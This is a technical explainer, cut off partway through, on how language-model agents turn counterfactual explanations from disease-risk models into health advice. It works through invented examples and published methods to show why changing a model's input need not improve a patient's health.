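# Language-model agents that turn counterfactual explanations into health advice, and the risks of unsafe or misleading recommendations

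## From a predicted risk to a piece of advice

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs to a predictive model would have to differ for its prediction to change. In health care, the inputs are measurements such as age, blood pressure or daily steps, and the prediction is usually a person's risk of some disease. For a patient at high risk, the explanation might be that the model would have put them in the low-risk group if their resting heart rate had been 72 instead of 80. Researchers have recently connected programs that compute these explanations to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The language model turns the changed numbers into advice in ordinary words, and in some systems it also answers the patient's questions about that advice.

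Counterfactual explanations are appealing because a patient who receives only a risk score has a reason to worry but no indication of what to do. But a counterfactual is only a calculation of how the prediction would change if an input changed, and turning it into advice about what someone should do with their body takes much more work.

### An invented risk model

A risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a person's chance of a disease or other outcome from measured features. A feature is one input of the model, such as age or body-mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Real risk models can have dozens of features and millions of internal parameters. The following one is invented, coefficients included, and has no medical standing, but it is small enough to work by hand:

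$$\text{log-odds} = -0.5 + 0.05\,(\text{resting heart rate} - 60) + 0.08\,(\text{BMI} - 25) - 0.15\,(\text{thousands of steps a day})$$

Log-odds express a probability $p$ as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A value of 0 means a risk of 50%, and positive values mean a higher risk.

A patient with a resting heart rate of 80 beats per minute, a BMI of 31 and 4,000 steps a day has log-odds of −0.5 + 1.0 + 0.48 − 0.6 = 0.38, or a risk of about 59%. If a clinic labels everyone above 50% "high risk", the patient's log-odds must fall by 0.38 to reach the threshold. Any one of three changes would achieve this: a heart rate 7.6 beats lower, a BMI 4.75 points lower, or about 2,530 more steps a day. Each of these, made slightly larger to get past the threshold, is a counterfactual, meaning a set of changed feature values for which the risk model would give a different, wanted prediction. There are infinitely many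 others. For example, a heart rate three beats lower, a BMI one point lower and 1,000 more steps a day would together also bring the risk to exactly 50%.

### How a program finds the change

With so many candidates, a program needs a rule for choosing. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, supplied the rule on which most later work builds. Their subject was automated decisions in general, and their standard example was a loan: a bank refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. Such a statement needs no account of the model's inner workings, which may be far too complicated to convey. The authors wanted the smallest change that gets the wanted result, and they wrote the search as

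$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the person's actual set of feature values, $x'$ is the changed set, $f(x')$ is the prediction for the changed set and $y'$ is the target prediction. The squared term penalises predictions that differ from the target, and the distance $d(x,x')$ penalises large changes from the person's actual values. In practice the program solves for $x'$, raises the weight $\lambda$, and solves again until the prediction is close enough to the target.

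Much hangs on the distance. Beats per minute and BMI points are different units, so some common scale has to come from somewhere. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between one person's value and the median of the group, and add up the results:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

To apply this to the invented patient, suppose the MADs are 6 beats, 4 BMI points and 2,500 steps.

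| Change | New values | Risk | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate down 7.6 | 72.4 beats per minute | 50% | 1.27 |
| BMI down 4.75 | 26.25 | 50% | 1.19 |
| About 2,530 more steps | about 6,530 a day | 50% | 1.01 |
| A little of each | 77 beats, BMI 30, 5,000 steps | 50% | 1.15 |

Taking more steps is the nearest change. In a population where step counts vary less, with a MAD of 1,500, the distance for steps rises to 1.69 and weight loss becomes the nearest change, even though the risk model is the same. The distance also doesn't measure effort, because the MAD reflects how much people differ from one another, which is a poor guide to how easily one person can change. For someone 1.75 metres tall, lowering BMI by 4.75 points means losing about 14.5 kilograms, and few people would consider that about as hard as a daily walk.

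Adding absolute changes, as this formula does, tends to produce answers that alter only a few features, which are easier to explain. Adding squared changes favours small shifts across all features. By the squared measure, the mixed change in the table, at 0.47, is much smaller than the steps, at 1.03. Wachter and colleagues show that a careless choice of distance can produce unrealistic counterfactuals. On data about law students, a plain squared distance led to grade-point averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grades stayed the same and the entrance-exam score changed instead.

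They also tried the method on health data, using a neural network that scored the diabetes risk of women of Pima heritage from eight variables. For one woman, the program returned the statement that a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3 would give a score of 0.51. This is correct about the network, but it is hard to see what the woman should do with it, and they did not claim that their method dealt with cause and effect.

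### Several answers, and some forbidden ones

A single nearest counterfactual is often no use to the person who receives it. If the invented patient has a bad knee, the answer about steps is a dead end, however near it is. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore had their program return a set of $k$ counterfactuals that differ from one another. They released it as DiCE, a software library whose name stands for the last three words of that title. It minimises

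$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\,\det(K)$$

where each $c_i$ is one counterfactual. The terms for prediction ("yloss") and distance do the same work as in the earlier formula. The new term is the determinant of a table $K$ whose entries are $1/(1+\text{dist}(c_i,c_j))$. With two counterfactuals the determinant is $1-a^2$, where $a$ is the entry for the pair. Two identical counterfactuals have $a=1$ and score 0. As they move apart, $a$ shrinks and the score climbs towards 1. Variety has a price, since a program that has to spread its answers out cannot keep them all close to the patient.

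An unrestricted search also finds changes that nobody can make. In tests by Mothilal and colleagues, one counterfactual for a bail applicant changed the person's race, and several for a low earner included getting married (married people in that dataset earn more). DiCE therefore lets the user choose which features may vary and set a range for each. Combinations of changes can still be absurd. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education broke one of two rules: age has to rise with a higher degree, because the degree takes time, and nobody loses a degree they already have.

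Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, build the restriction into their definition of recourse, which is a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable inputs. Their method searches only among changes that are feasible for that person. Some features, such as age, are immutable, and others, such as whether someone holds a doctorate, can change in only one direction. For linear models, including the invented one, the method can also prove that no feasible change exists. Whether one exists depends partly on the decision threshold. If the clinic set it at 20% instead of 50%, the invented patient would need a BMI of about 9, a resting heart rate of about 45, or nearly 16,000 steps a day. A BMI of 9 is not survivable, so any sensible bound on BMI rules it out. With tight enough bounds on the other two features as well, the patient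 has no recourse.

Researchers define "recourse" in different ways. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, collect several definitions and separate two questions that the field had often conflated: what profile would have led to the desired decision, and what actions would have produced that profile. They found that the great majority of methods answer only the first question. The definition that includes actions is more useful in health, so recourse here means actions recommended to a person to change an unwanted prediction or outcome.

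DiCE remains a standard tool, and *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as well suited to finance and health care. Its settings do less for patients than their names suggest. In a typical use, reported in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the researchers fixed age and sex and let DiCE change ten "modifiable" blood markers. "Modifiable" here means that the software may change the number, although patients cannot adjust a blood marker directly. The permitted range, as the same paper points out, limits the final value but not the size of the change, so DiCE can still propose a very large change for a patient who starts far outside the range.

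### Crossing the line

Moving from "high risk" to "low risk" can sound like a larger improvement than it is. The invented patient's risk falls from 59% to 50%, so if the model is right, half of all patients with the new numbers would still get the disease. The label can mislead much more than that. If the same patient started at 6,400 steps a day, the risk would be 50.5%, and 200 more steps would change the label by lowering the risk less than one percentage point, to 49.8%. Going from 6,600 steps to 8,600 would cut the risk from 49.8% to 42.3% without changing the label.

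The usual search formulas do little to correct this, because they aim for small changes. The diabetes demonstration by Wachter and colleagues targeted a score of 0.5, which is the decision boundary. When the desired result is "low risk", DiCE's penalty falls to zero once the log-odds reach −1, a risk of about 27%, so it does not reward any further reduction. An optional final step then reverses small changes as long as the predicted class holds, which can bring the result close to the boundary again. Mothilal and colleagues had a good reason for this design, since larger changes are harder to make. It suits loans, which a bank either grants or refuses, but disease has no such threshold at 50%.

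In their earlier work on type 2 diabetes, Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues found that the nearest counterfactuals lay close to the boundary of the low-risk group, and they concluded that such small changes might not lower a patient's risk. In *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations* (2022), they shrank the region that counts as low risk, so that a patient has to make larger changes to reach it. Some of the seven clinicians who reviewed the resulting recommendations still found particular changes too small to matter clinically.

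### The chain from data to conversation

Here, an agent is a language model that can call tools (other programs) and use their results in a conversation. A health agent of this kind chains together patient data, a prediction, a generator that searches for counterfactuals, selection among them, translation into words, a check, and the conversation. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot about heart-disease risk that includes the whole chain. Other systems cover most of it in different ways.

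The data come from medical records, questionnaires and wearable devices, and they have gaps. *IMPACT* (Mohanty, Francis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for preventing several diseases at once. The system fills a gap by carrying the last reading forward or estimating the value from similar records, so a step count may be partly a guess before it reaches any model. The user picks the diseases to guard against, and a separate model predicts the risk of each one.

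IMPACT uses a genetic algorithm as its generator. It starts from a population of candidate feature values, scores each candidate against all the risk models, keeps those that no other candidate beats on every model, and breeds new ones from them until the results stabilize. This is meant to avoid changes that lower the risk of one disease but raise the risk of another. *Counterfactual Modeling With Fine-Tuned LLMs for Health Intervention Design* instead uses a language model to generate counterfactuals, partly because a prompted language model doesn't need access to the risk model's internals, as older methods often do. But a counterfactual written by a language model is a guess about what the risk model will predict until someone runs the new values through that model.

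Counterfactual generators usually return several candidates, so a system needs a way to choose among them. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) has a language model explain a set of candidates produced by DiCE to the person concerned. In the system that Google researchers Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) describe in *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories*, the choice is made before the language model is used. A model of wearable-sensor data projects a person's body measurements over 12 weeks under different amounts of walking, sleep and cardio exercise. The system converts each projection into a "health age", which summarizes heart and metabolic health in years. It then ranks the options by how many years they take off and how much effort they need. It measures effort against the person's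 own recent habits, which is a better measure than variation across a population. For one participant, the largest projected gain was 6.7 years, but the system picked a plan with a gain of 1.3 years because the larger change looked unsustainable. A language model then writes up the chosen scenario as a coaching plan. So far the researchers have produced and assessed these plans only offline, using past data.

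In the translation step, a language model turns changed feature values into suggested interventions, described in ordinary words. Interventions are things a person or clinician does in the world, such as walking daily or changing a drug. Not every system completes this step. IMPACT uses Google's Gemini model mainly to turn the user's sentences into database queries, and its recommendation can be a bare value, such as a BMI of 20.68153, which leaves the patient to work out how to reach it. For a person 1.75 metres tall, the last digit of that BMI represents about 0.03 grams of body weight.

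A check can test whether the text is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the risk model and generator computed. Even a small slip can fail this test. If the language model rounds the invented patient's 2,533 steps to 2,500, the risk comes out at 50.1% and the label stays "high". A check can also screen the advice itself. For this, Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend fixed rules against counter-intuitive results, such as telling an overweight young person to exercise less, followed by an LLM judge, a language model that scores or checks another model's output.

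Suppose the invented patient then replies that walking hurts. The agent can hold steps at 4,000 and call the generator again. The remaining options are a lower heart rate, a lower BMI or both.

### "Lower your heart rate"

An actionable feature is one that a person can change directly through behaviour. In the invented model, only step count is actionable. Heart rate and BMI respond to behaviour too, but slowly and by more than one route.

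The sentence "lower your resting heart rate by eight beats" doesn't include a way to do that, so the language model has to supply one. It might suggest regular exercise, less caffeine, or asking a doctor about a drug that slows the heart. These are very different recommendations, but the formula has no term for any of them and returns the same risk of just under 50% whichever one produced the lower reading. The language model writes "exercise" rather than "medication" because of its training and instructions. The advice may be good, but the risk model provides no evidence for it. A patient who reads the advice next to a precise risk score could easily think otherwise.

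Some published examples widen the gap between counterfactual and advice by changing features that patients cannot set directly. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* gives an example in which a patient's ST depression, a feature of an electrocardiogram trace, falls from 1.8 to 0.4 and LDL cholesterol drops by about 30 mg/dL. The paper reasonably presents these figures as goals for doctor and patient to discuss, if they are medically possible, but the goals do not include steps for reaching them. The gap is wider in *LLM-based feature selection and counterfactual explanations applied to functional connectivity analysis*, where the features are the strengths of connections between brain regions in people with schizophrenia. A language model turns changes in these strengths into what the paper calls "action recommendations". Because people cannot set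 the connections in their own brains to chosen values, every action in such a recommendation has to come from the language model.

There are two obvious ways to narrow the gap. One is to search only over behaviours. Lee and colleagues set targets only for steps, sleep and cardio exercise, and treat resting heart rate as a projected result. The other is to restrict the language model to a fixed list of actions. *CARRE* (2026) does this for customer retention, so the language model cannot invent an action. A clinic could write such a list too. That would move the medical judgement from the language model to whoever writes the list, which seems better, but somebody would still have to know which action suits which patient.

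Suppose the patient's knee is fine after all, and the agent writes, "Walk 3,000 more steps a day and you will no longer be at high risk." A reader is likely to infer that the model's output will change, that the patient's health will improve, and that the patient can do it safely.

The claim about the output is true, since the invented model gives a risk of 48% at 7,000 steps, and anyone who has the model can quickly confirm it. Researchers measure this property as validity, the share of counterfactuals that change the prediction. DiCE scored close to 100% in tests by Mothilal and colleagues on data about income, loans, credit and bail.

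The claim about health needs a different kind of evidence, because a model can predict an outcome well from a feature even when changing that feature would not change the outcome. In *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026) treat the gap between predicting an outcome and knowing what would help a given patient as an open problem for medical AI. They consider the best source of such knowledge about an individual to be N-of-1 trials, in which one person alternates between treatments and compares the results.

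Whether the patient can safely walk the extra distance depends on their joints, medicines, past heart trouble and perhaps the road outside their house, none of which are inputs to the formula.

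## Why changing a model's input is not the same as treating a patient

A risk model summarises how features such as walking were associated with disease in the people whose data its builders used. Those people walked as much as they did for their own reasons, not because anyone assigned them an amount, and some of those reasons also affect health.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 have an undiagnosed lung illness. The illness makes walking tiring, so 160 of those 200 walk little, compared with 240 of the 800 healthy people. Over the following years, 60% of the ill people and 10% of the healthy people develop heart disease, and how much they walk has no effect on whether they do.

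| | Walk little | Walk a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 160 people, 96 get heart disease | 40 people, 24 get it |
| Healthy | 240 people, 24 get it | 560 people, 56 get it |
| Everyone | 400 people, 120 get it (30%) | 600 people, 80 get it (13%) |

A risk model with step count as its only input would correctly predict a 30% risk of heart disease for people who walk little and 13% for those who walk a lot. For anyone who walks little, its counterfactual would be to walk a lot, which would always lower the predicted risk to 13%. If everyone took this advice, 200 people would still get heart disease, as many as before.

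### Observing a value and setting it

A structural causal model (SCM) represents this difference with a list of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for all unrecorded influences. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a causal graph. In the town, arrows run from illness to both steps and heart disease, but no arrow runs from steps to heart disease.

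Observing that someone walks a lot changes none of the equations. It only selects people who already walk a lot, few of whom are ill. Setting the step count means replacing its equation with a fixed value, which removes the arrow from illness to steps. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation as "do". For the whole town, the probability of heart disease is 13% given that a person walks a lot and 20% given do(walk a lot). An ordinary risk model estimates the first probability, but advice depends on the second.

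### Acting on one feature moves the others

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) argues against using nearest counterfactuals as advice because changing a model's input is different from acting in the world. A program that turns a counterfactual directly into instructions relies on the assumptions that a person can change the listed features without changing any others, and that a larger distance from the person's current values means more effort.

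Both assumptions fail in the paper's example of a bank that adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings and lends if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactual is $5,000 more in savings. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, and the two increases together close the gap. By the paper's measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as the extra savings, although it puts the applicant farther from the starting point.

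The invented patient, with a resting heart rate of 80, a BMI of 31 and 4,000 steps a day, is in a similar position. Suppose that walking slows the resting heart by one beat per minute for each extra 1,000 steps, according to the equation

$$\text{resting heart rate} = 78 - (\text{thousands of steps a day}) + U$$

where $U$ is the person's own deviation from the general pattern. Working out what walking would do for this patient takes three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction. Abduction recovers $U$: at 4,000 steps the equation gives 74, the patient has 80, so $U$ is 6. Action replaces the step count with a new value. Prediction then runs the equations forward with $U$ still at 6. At 5,900 steps a day the heart rate comes out at 78.1, and the log-odds of disease are −0.5 + 0.905 + 0.48 − 0.885 = 0. About 1,900 extra steps therefore reach the 50% threshold, compared with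 the 2,530 that the plain counterfactual demanded. Each 1,000 steps lowers the log-odds by 0.15 directly and by another 0.05 through the heart rate.

A counterfactual can also recommend too small a change. Suppose walking more doesn't affect the patient's heart rate but makes them hungrier, so that each extra 1,000 steps adds half a point of BMI. Then 2,530 more steps would leave the risk at about 52.5%, which is still "high", and the patient would need about 3,450 more steps instead. Karimi and colleagues give a farming example in which a counterfactual recommends higher ground for a rice paddy. Higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield may not change.

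They also prove that changing only the features in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the counterfactual's values only if none of those features influences any other feature. In the invented model, the heart rate meets this condition because it is at the end of the causal chain, and the step count doesn't. But the patient cannot change their heart rate directly.

Their alternative is to search for the set of interventions that takes the least effort and whose consequences, worked out through the SCM, change the prediction. For one applicant in German credit data, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method proposed waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Across 50 rejected applicants, ignoring the causal links made the recommended actions take 39% more effort on average with one predictive model and 65% more with another. These figures are based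 on the assumption that the authors' own causal graph, and the equations they fitted by linear regression, are correct.

A treatment does not always set a value in the body outright. Injected insulin, an example from Karimi and colleagues, adds to the body's own regulation of blood sugar and cannot switch it off. They therefore model such a treatment as an addition to the existing equation, and replace the equation only for treatments such as amputation. They also point out that one action may change several features at once. Taking up walking, for example, could easily change a person's steps, weight and sleep.

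### No guarantee without the true equations

The figure of 1,900 steps came from a made-up equation for heart rate. A real system would have to estimate that equation from data. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that recourse can in general be guaranteed only if the true structural equations are known, unless the features a person acts on influence no others. No amount or kind of data can provide this guarantee, including data from randomised experiments.

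Suppose researchers assign people at random to walk more or to carry on as before, and in both groups half the people end up with a resting heart rate of 70 and half with 80. Walking may affect nobody's heart rate, or it may turn every 80 into a 70 and every 70 into an 80. The second explanation makes no physiological sense, but it fits the results equally well. For a patient whose heart rate is 80, the first explanation implies that walking more would change nothing, and the second implies that it would lower the rate by ten beats per minute. The trial can't show which is right, because nobody can observe the same patient both walking more and not walking more at the same time. The paper's proof uses two three-variable models that likewise fit the same experimental results but imply different effects for an individual.

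N-of-1 trials on a single patient come fairly close to that impossible comparison. They assume that the person is much the same in every period and that each treatment's effects fade before the next begins. This seems reasonable for caffeine and heart rate, but such trials are unworkable for a disease that takes decades to appear.

The theorem rules out only guarantees, which doctors do not usually offer either. Karimi and colleagues propose two methods that aim instead for a high probability of success.

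One keeps its focus on the individual. It assumes that each feature is an unknown function of its causes plus bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, averages over the many functions that fit the data, and demands a safety margin:

$$\mathbb{E}[h] \ge 0.5 + \gamma\sqrt{\text{Var}[h]}$$

Here $h$ is the model's probability of the desired result after the action, and a larger $\gamma$ means more caution. Suppose the program estimates that 1,000 steps lower the invented patient's heart rate by one beat, with a standard deviation of half a beat. With $\gamma = 2$, a value used in some of the paper's experiments, it would recommend about 2,530 extra steps, because the allowance for uncertainty cancels the entire benefit of accounting for the effect on heart rate.

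The other method estimates the average effect of an action among people who resemble the patient, rather than its effect on that patient. It does not assume any particular form for the equations.

The paper tested both methods on loan applications simulated from known equations. With one type of classifier, advice based on a simple linear approximation of those equations changed the decision for only 19% of applicants. The Gaussian method succeeded for all of them and a version of the similar-people method for 94%, both by recommending larger changes. But the methods were given the correct causal graph, and the simulation had no hidden common causes like the illness in the invented town.

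### When only the prediction improves

All of this still concerns the model's output. A program may trace how each effect of walking changes the prediction without checking whether the patient gets better.

*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) calls recourse meaningful only if it improves both the prediction and the outcome being predicted. In its car insurance example, defensive drivers tend to own minivans, so an insurer that cannot observe how people drive may use a model that rates minivans as low risk. Buying a minivan would then improve someone's rating without changing how they drive.

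The same can happen to the invented patient. Suppose the starting estimate of 59% is right, but hidden illness accounts for most of the link between few steps and disease, so that each extra 1,000 steps lowers the patient's log-odds by a total of 0.03 rather than the model's 0.20. After the patient adds 1,900 steps a day, the model predicts a risk of 50%, but the actual risk is 58%. A clinic that schedules follow-up by risk label might then stop calling in a patient whose risk has hardly changed, leaving that patient worse off than with no advice.

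In a later paper, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, set out the two aims side by side. Causal recourse of the earlier kind looks for the cheapest action $a$ that satisfies the first line below. Their method uses the second:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid do(a), x) \ge \gamma$$
$$P(Y=1 \mid do(a), x) \ge \gamma$$

$\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ is the real outcome, 1 is the favourable value, and $x$ is what is known about the person beforehand. The two lines differ only in that the first uses the prediction and the second uses the real outcome. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to admit only visitors who are unlikely to have Covid, and the model's inputs include symptoms. Cough drops would satisfy the first line by easing symptoms, but only something like vaccination, which lowers the risk of infection, could satisfy the second.

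They then simulated four such settings, one of them modelled on a real Covid screening tool. In the three settings where some features were effects of the outcome, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse changed the decision as promised but almost never improved the real outcome. In the remaining setting, where every feature was a cause, causal recourse improved the outcome only about half the time, as should be expected with a 50% threshold. Improvement-focused recourse reliably improved the outcome, but it required more of people, and the experiment supplied it with correct causal knowledge. The paper acknowledges that such knowledge is rarely available, but maintains that "guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible".

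Advice that changes a model's input without improving the patient's health can stop working once many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when many people follow a model's recommendations and its owner then refits the model to the new data. Suppose a low resting heart rate predicts health mainly because fit people have one, and many patients reach the target with a drug that slows the heart. A low heart rate then stops being a reliable sign of fitness, and a refitted model gives it less weight. Patients who followed the advice could be labelled "high risk" again. In the paper's experiments, both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often failed in this way, while the improvement-focused method remained valid across a wide range of settings. The paper recommends acting only on causes of the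 outcome.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

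The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients who also had asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without it, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

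This fault differs from the one in the invented town because it needs no hidden common cause. Asthma led to intensive care, which led to survival, so in a sense asthma did lower the risk, as long as hospitals kept treating it as an emergency. If somebody used the model to change that policy, the pattern would no longer hold.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but its leaders decided not to use them on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they couldn't find out what similar problems the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead, because anyone can read and correct the weight on each feature. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the same research. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients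 also got earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, the 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, without anyone knowing.

A counterfactual generator applied to such a model could propose a history of asthma as a way to avoid dying of pneumonia. A language model would presumably not pass that on, but other bad suggestions drawn from the same dataset would be harder to recognize. Doctors did not measure blood urea nitrogen, an indicator of kidney function, in most of the patients, and the dataset records a missing or presumably normal value as 0. Since doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well, the model associates 0 with low risk. A generator could therefore recommend lowering the value to 0, and a language model could turn that into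 sensible-sounding advice about kidney health, even though the 0 means that nobody did the test.

Heart rate has the same problem, but worse. The recorded value is 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient has a value between 40 and 120. A target of 72 would pass a plausibility check that only tests whether a value lies within the range of the data, although the model was never fitted to anyone with a recorded rate near 72.

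Counterfactuals can still help people check or challenge a model's decision, which König and colleagues (2022) call contestability and distinguish from recourse. "Your predicted risk would be lower if you had asthma" is terrible advice, but it is strong evidence that something is wrong with the model. Removing the asthma term fixes that fault but does not make the other terms causal, and Caruana and colleagues warn that some of them would change if the model were retrained with different features.

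### Causal graphs from a person's own data

An agent that lacks causal knowledge might get it from the patient's own data. Yang and Rahmani (2025) tried this for diet in *Personalized Causal Graph Reasoning for LLMs*, using about ten days of continuous glucose readings, activity-tracker data and complete meal logs from each of 34 people. From the first half of each person's records, about fifteen meals at three a day, a program built a causal graph linking nutrients and activity to the rise in glucose after eating. It used the PC algorithm, which removes the link between two variables if they are found to be unrelated when others are held fixed. A linear model then estimated the strength of each remaining link. GPT-4o received the strongest paths in words (for example, carbohydrates raise this person's glucose a lot and fibre lowers it somewhat), looked up suitable foods, estimated their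 effect from the graph and wrote a recommendation.

Over the two hours after a meal, the recommended foods lowered the area under the glucose curve by an average of 412, in the paper's units, compared with the person's usual meals. An earlier system that retrieved facts from a causal graph in a fixed way lowered it by 307, while GPT-4o with no graph raised it by 150. Over the first half hour, the earlier system did slightly better.

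No participant ate any of these foods as part of the test. The researchers calculated the effects from a second causal graph, built from all of the same person's records, including the half the agent had already used. A factor missing from both graphs cannot lower the agent's score, and the researchers list sleep, stress, hormones and gut bacteria among the things they left out. So the score mainly measures how well a graph built from half the data agrees with one built from all of it. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o uses the information but very weak evidence about anyone's glucose, and the researchers call for trials.

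*Personalized Counterfactual Framework* (Subramanian and Rahmani, 2025) used far more data per person, an average of 7.8 months from 20 students with smart rings and watches. It still added the records of the three most similar students to each student's own. Its projections of the effects of more activity or less sleep had a median plausibility of 0.96, meaning that the projected values stayed within realistic bodily limits, but the program clips values to realistic limits as it runs. The paper presents the tool as a source of hypotheses and does not compare its projections with real changes in behaviour.

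A personal causal graph is reliable only if the records are long enough, the person stays much the same, and nothing unrecorded drives both the behaviour and the measurement. As the survey by Karimi and colleagues notes, observational data alone cannot identify a causal graph, whoever the data come from. The same caution applies to Google's 12-week projections, because their sensor model was trained on observational data.

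Glucose after meals is also about the most favourable case for a personal graph, because the response comes within two hours and can be observed after each of three daily meals. A patient hoping to avoid a first heart attack has no heart attacks in their records, so their graph can only include intermediate measurements such as heart rate. Evidence linking those measurements to disease has to come from other people's data.

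The language model then has to act on what the graph contains. Yang and Rahmani had seen language models make bad recommendations even when given the correct effects of nutrients, so they added the simulation step. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in clinical agents, which can retrieve the right information and then give a recommendation that ignores it. The paper proposes altering what the tools return and checking whether the recommendation changes as it should. This would expose an agent that recommends fibre to everybody, because it would still recommend fibre when given a graph in which fibre has no effect.

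### Averages over similar patients

An agent could instead rely on the average effect of an action on people like the patient. This is the second method of Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, and it does not predict how one individual will respond.

Here, "like the patient" means sharing only the features that the action does not change. If walking affects heart rate but not BMI, the invented patient's group consists of people with a BMI of 31, whatever their heart rate. If people were instead selected by their heart rate after taking up walking, the patient might not belong to the group. But the method therefore has to ignore the patient's heart rate of 80, which may be the best available clue that something else is wrong. König and colleagues describe the same loss of information in their Covid example, where a visitor's symptoms cannot be used to estimate what a vaccination would do for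 that visitor.

The method also assumes a correct causal graph, no hidden common causes, and enough people in the group who actually took the action. It fails in the invented town when the illness is undiagnosed. "Similar" people there have a risk of 13% if they walk a lot and 30% if they walk little, so the method would estimate that walking lowers risk by 17 percentage points, when the true benefit is zero. More data would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

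Randomised trials remove confounding by hidden causes, and researchers have developed many machine-learning methods that use trial data to estimate individual effects. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) argues that very few researchers check these methods properly. Most studies test them on synthetic data. Others apply them to a real trial and treat a reasonable-looking spread of individual effects as evidence that the method works, but a method that was fitting noise would also produce a spread.

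### Only what trials support

The most restrictive option is to let the agent recommend only actions that have improved the outcome in randomised trials. If researchers in the invented town had randomly assigned people to walk a lot or a little, they would have found heart disease in about 20% of both groups, so the agent could not recommend walking. They would have reached this result without discovering the illness, drawing a graph or writing an equation, which seems to me a decisive advantage for health advice.

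 It still leaves several things to assume.

For a trial to support the advice, the patient has to resemble the people in the trial, who may have been younger or free of other diseases. The advice also has to match the action that was tested, and a message on a phone is not equivalent to a supervised walking programme three times a week. The trial must have measured the disease itself, because showing that an action lowers heart rate does not show that it prevents heart attacks. Somebody also has to match each changed feature to a tested action and keep those matches up to date.

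Even when a change to a model's input perfectly matches a treatment, the estimated effect is an average. By the impossibility result, a trial in which walking helps on average cannot establish that it will help a particular patient. Doctors accept that limit every day, and an agent can too if it words its advice accordingly.

The agent should also take the size of the promised benefit from the trial that tested the action. If it takes "walking" from a trial and "your risk falls from 59% to 50%" from the risk model, it promises a benefit that the trial didn't test. The risk model can still identify who might need advice, and the generator can suggest which subject to raise first. An agent that relied on trials for both the action and the benefit would often have less to offer than its generator proposes, and it might have nothing to offer for a feature such as the strength of a connection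 between two brain regions.

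## Tests on patient data of the changes that programs propose

Researchers usually test a generator on stored records. They select patients whom a risk model labels "high risk", have the generator propose changed values, and score the proposals by formula. No patients change their exercise or diet as part of the test. Several papers also print some of the proposed values, and a reader with a little medical knowledge can find problems in them that the scores don't reflect.

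### Four scores

Let $x_i$ be the actual feature values of patient $i$, $x'_i$ the proposed values, $f$ the risk model and $y^*$ the wanted prediction. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, compare 27 generators and define three of the usual scores, averaged over $N$ people, as

$$\text{validity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i)=y^*\big]$$
$$\text{distance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-x'_i\rVert_2$$
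$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-x'_i\rVert_0$$

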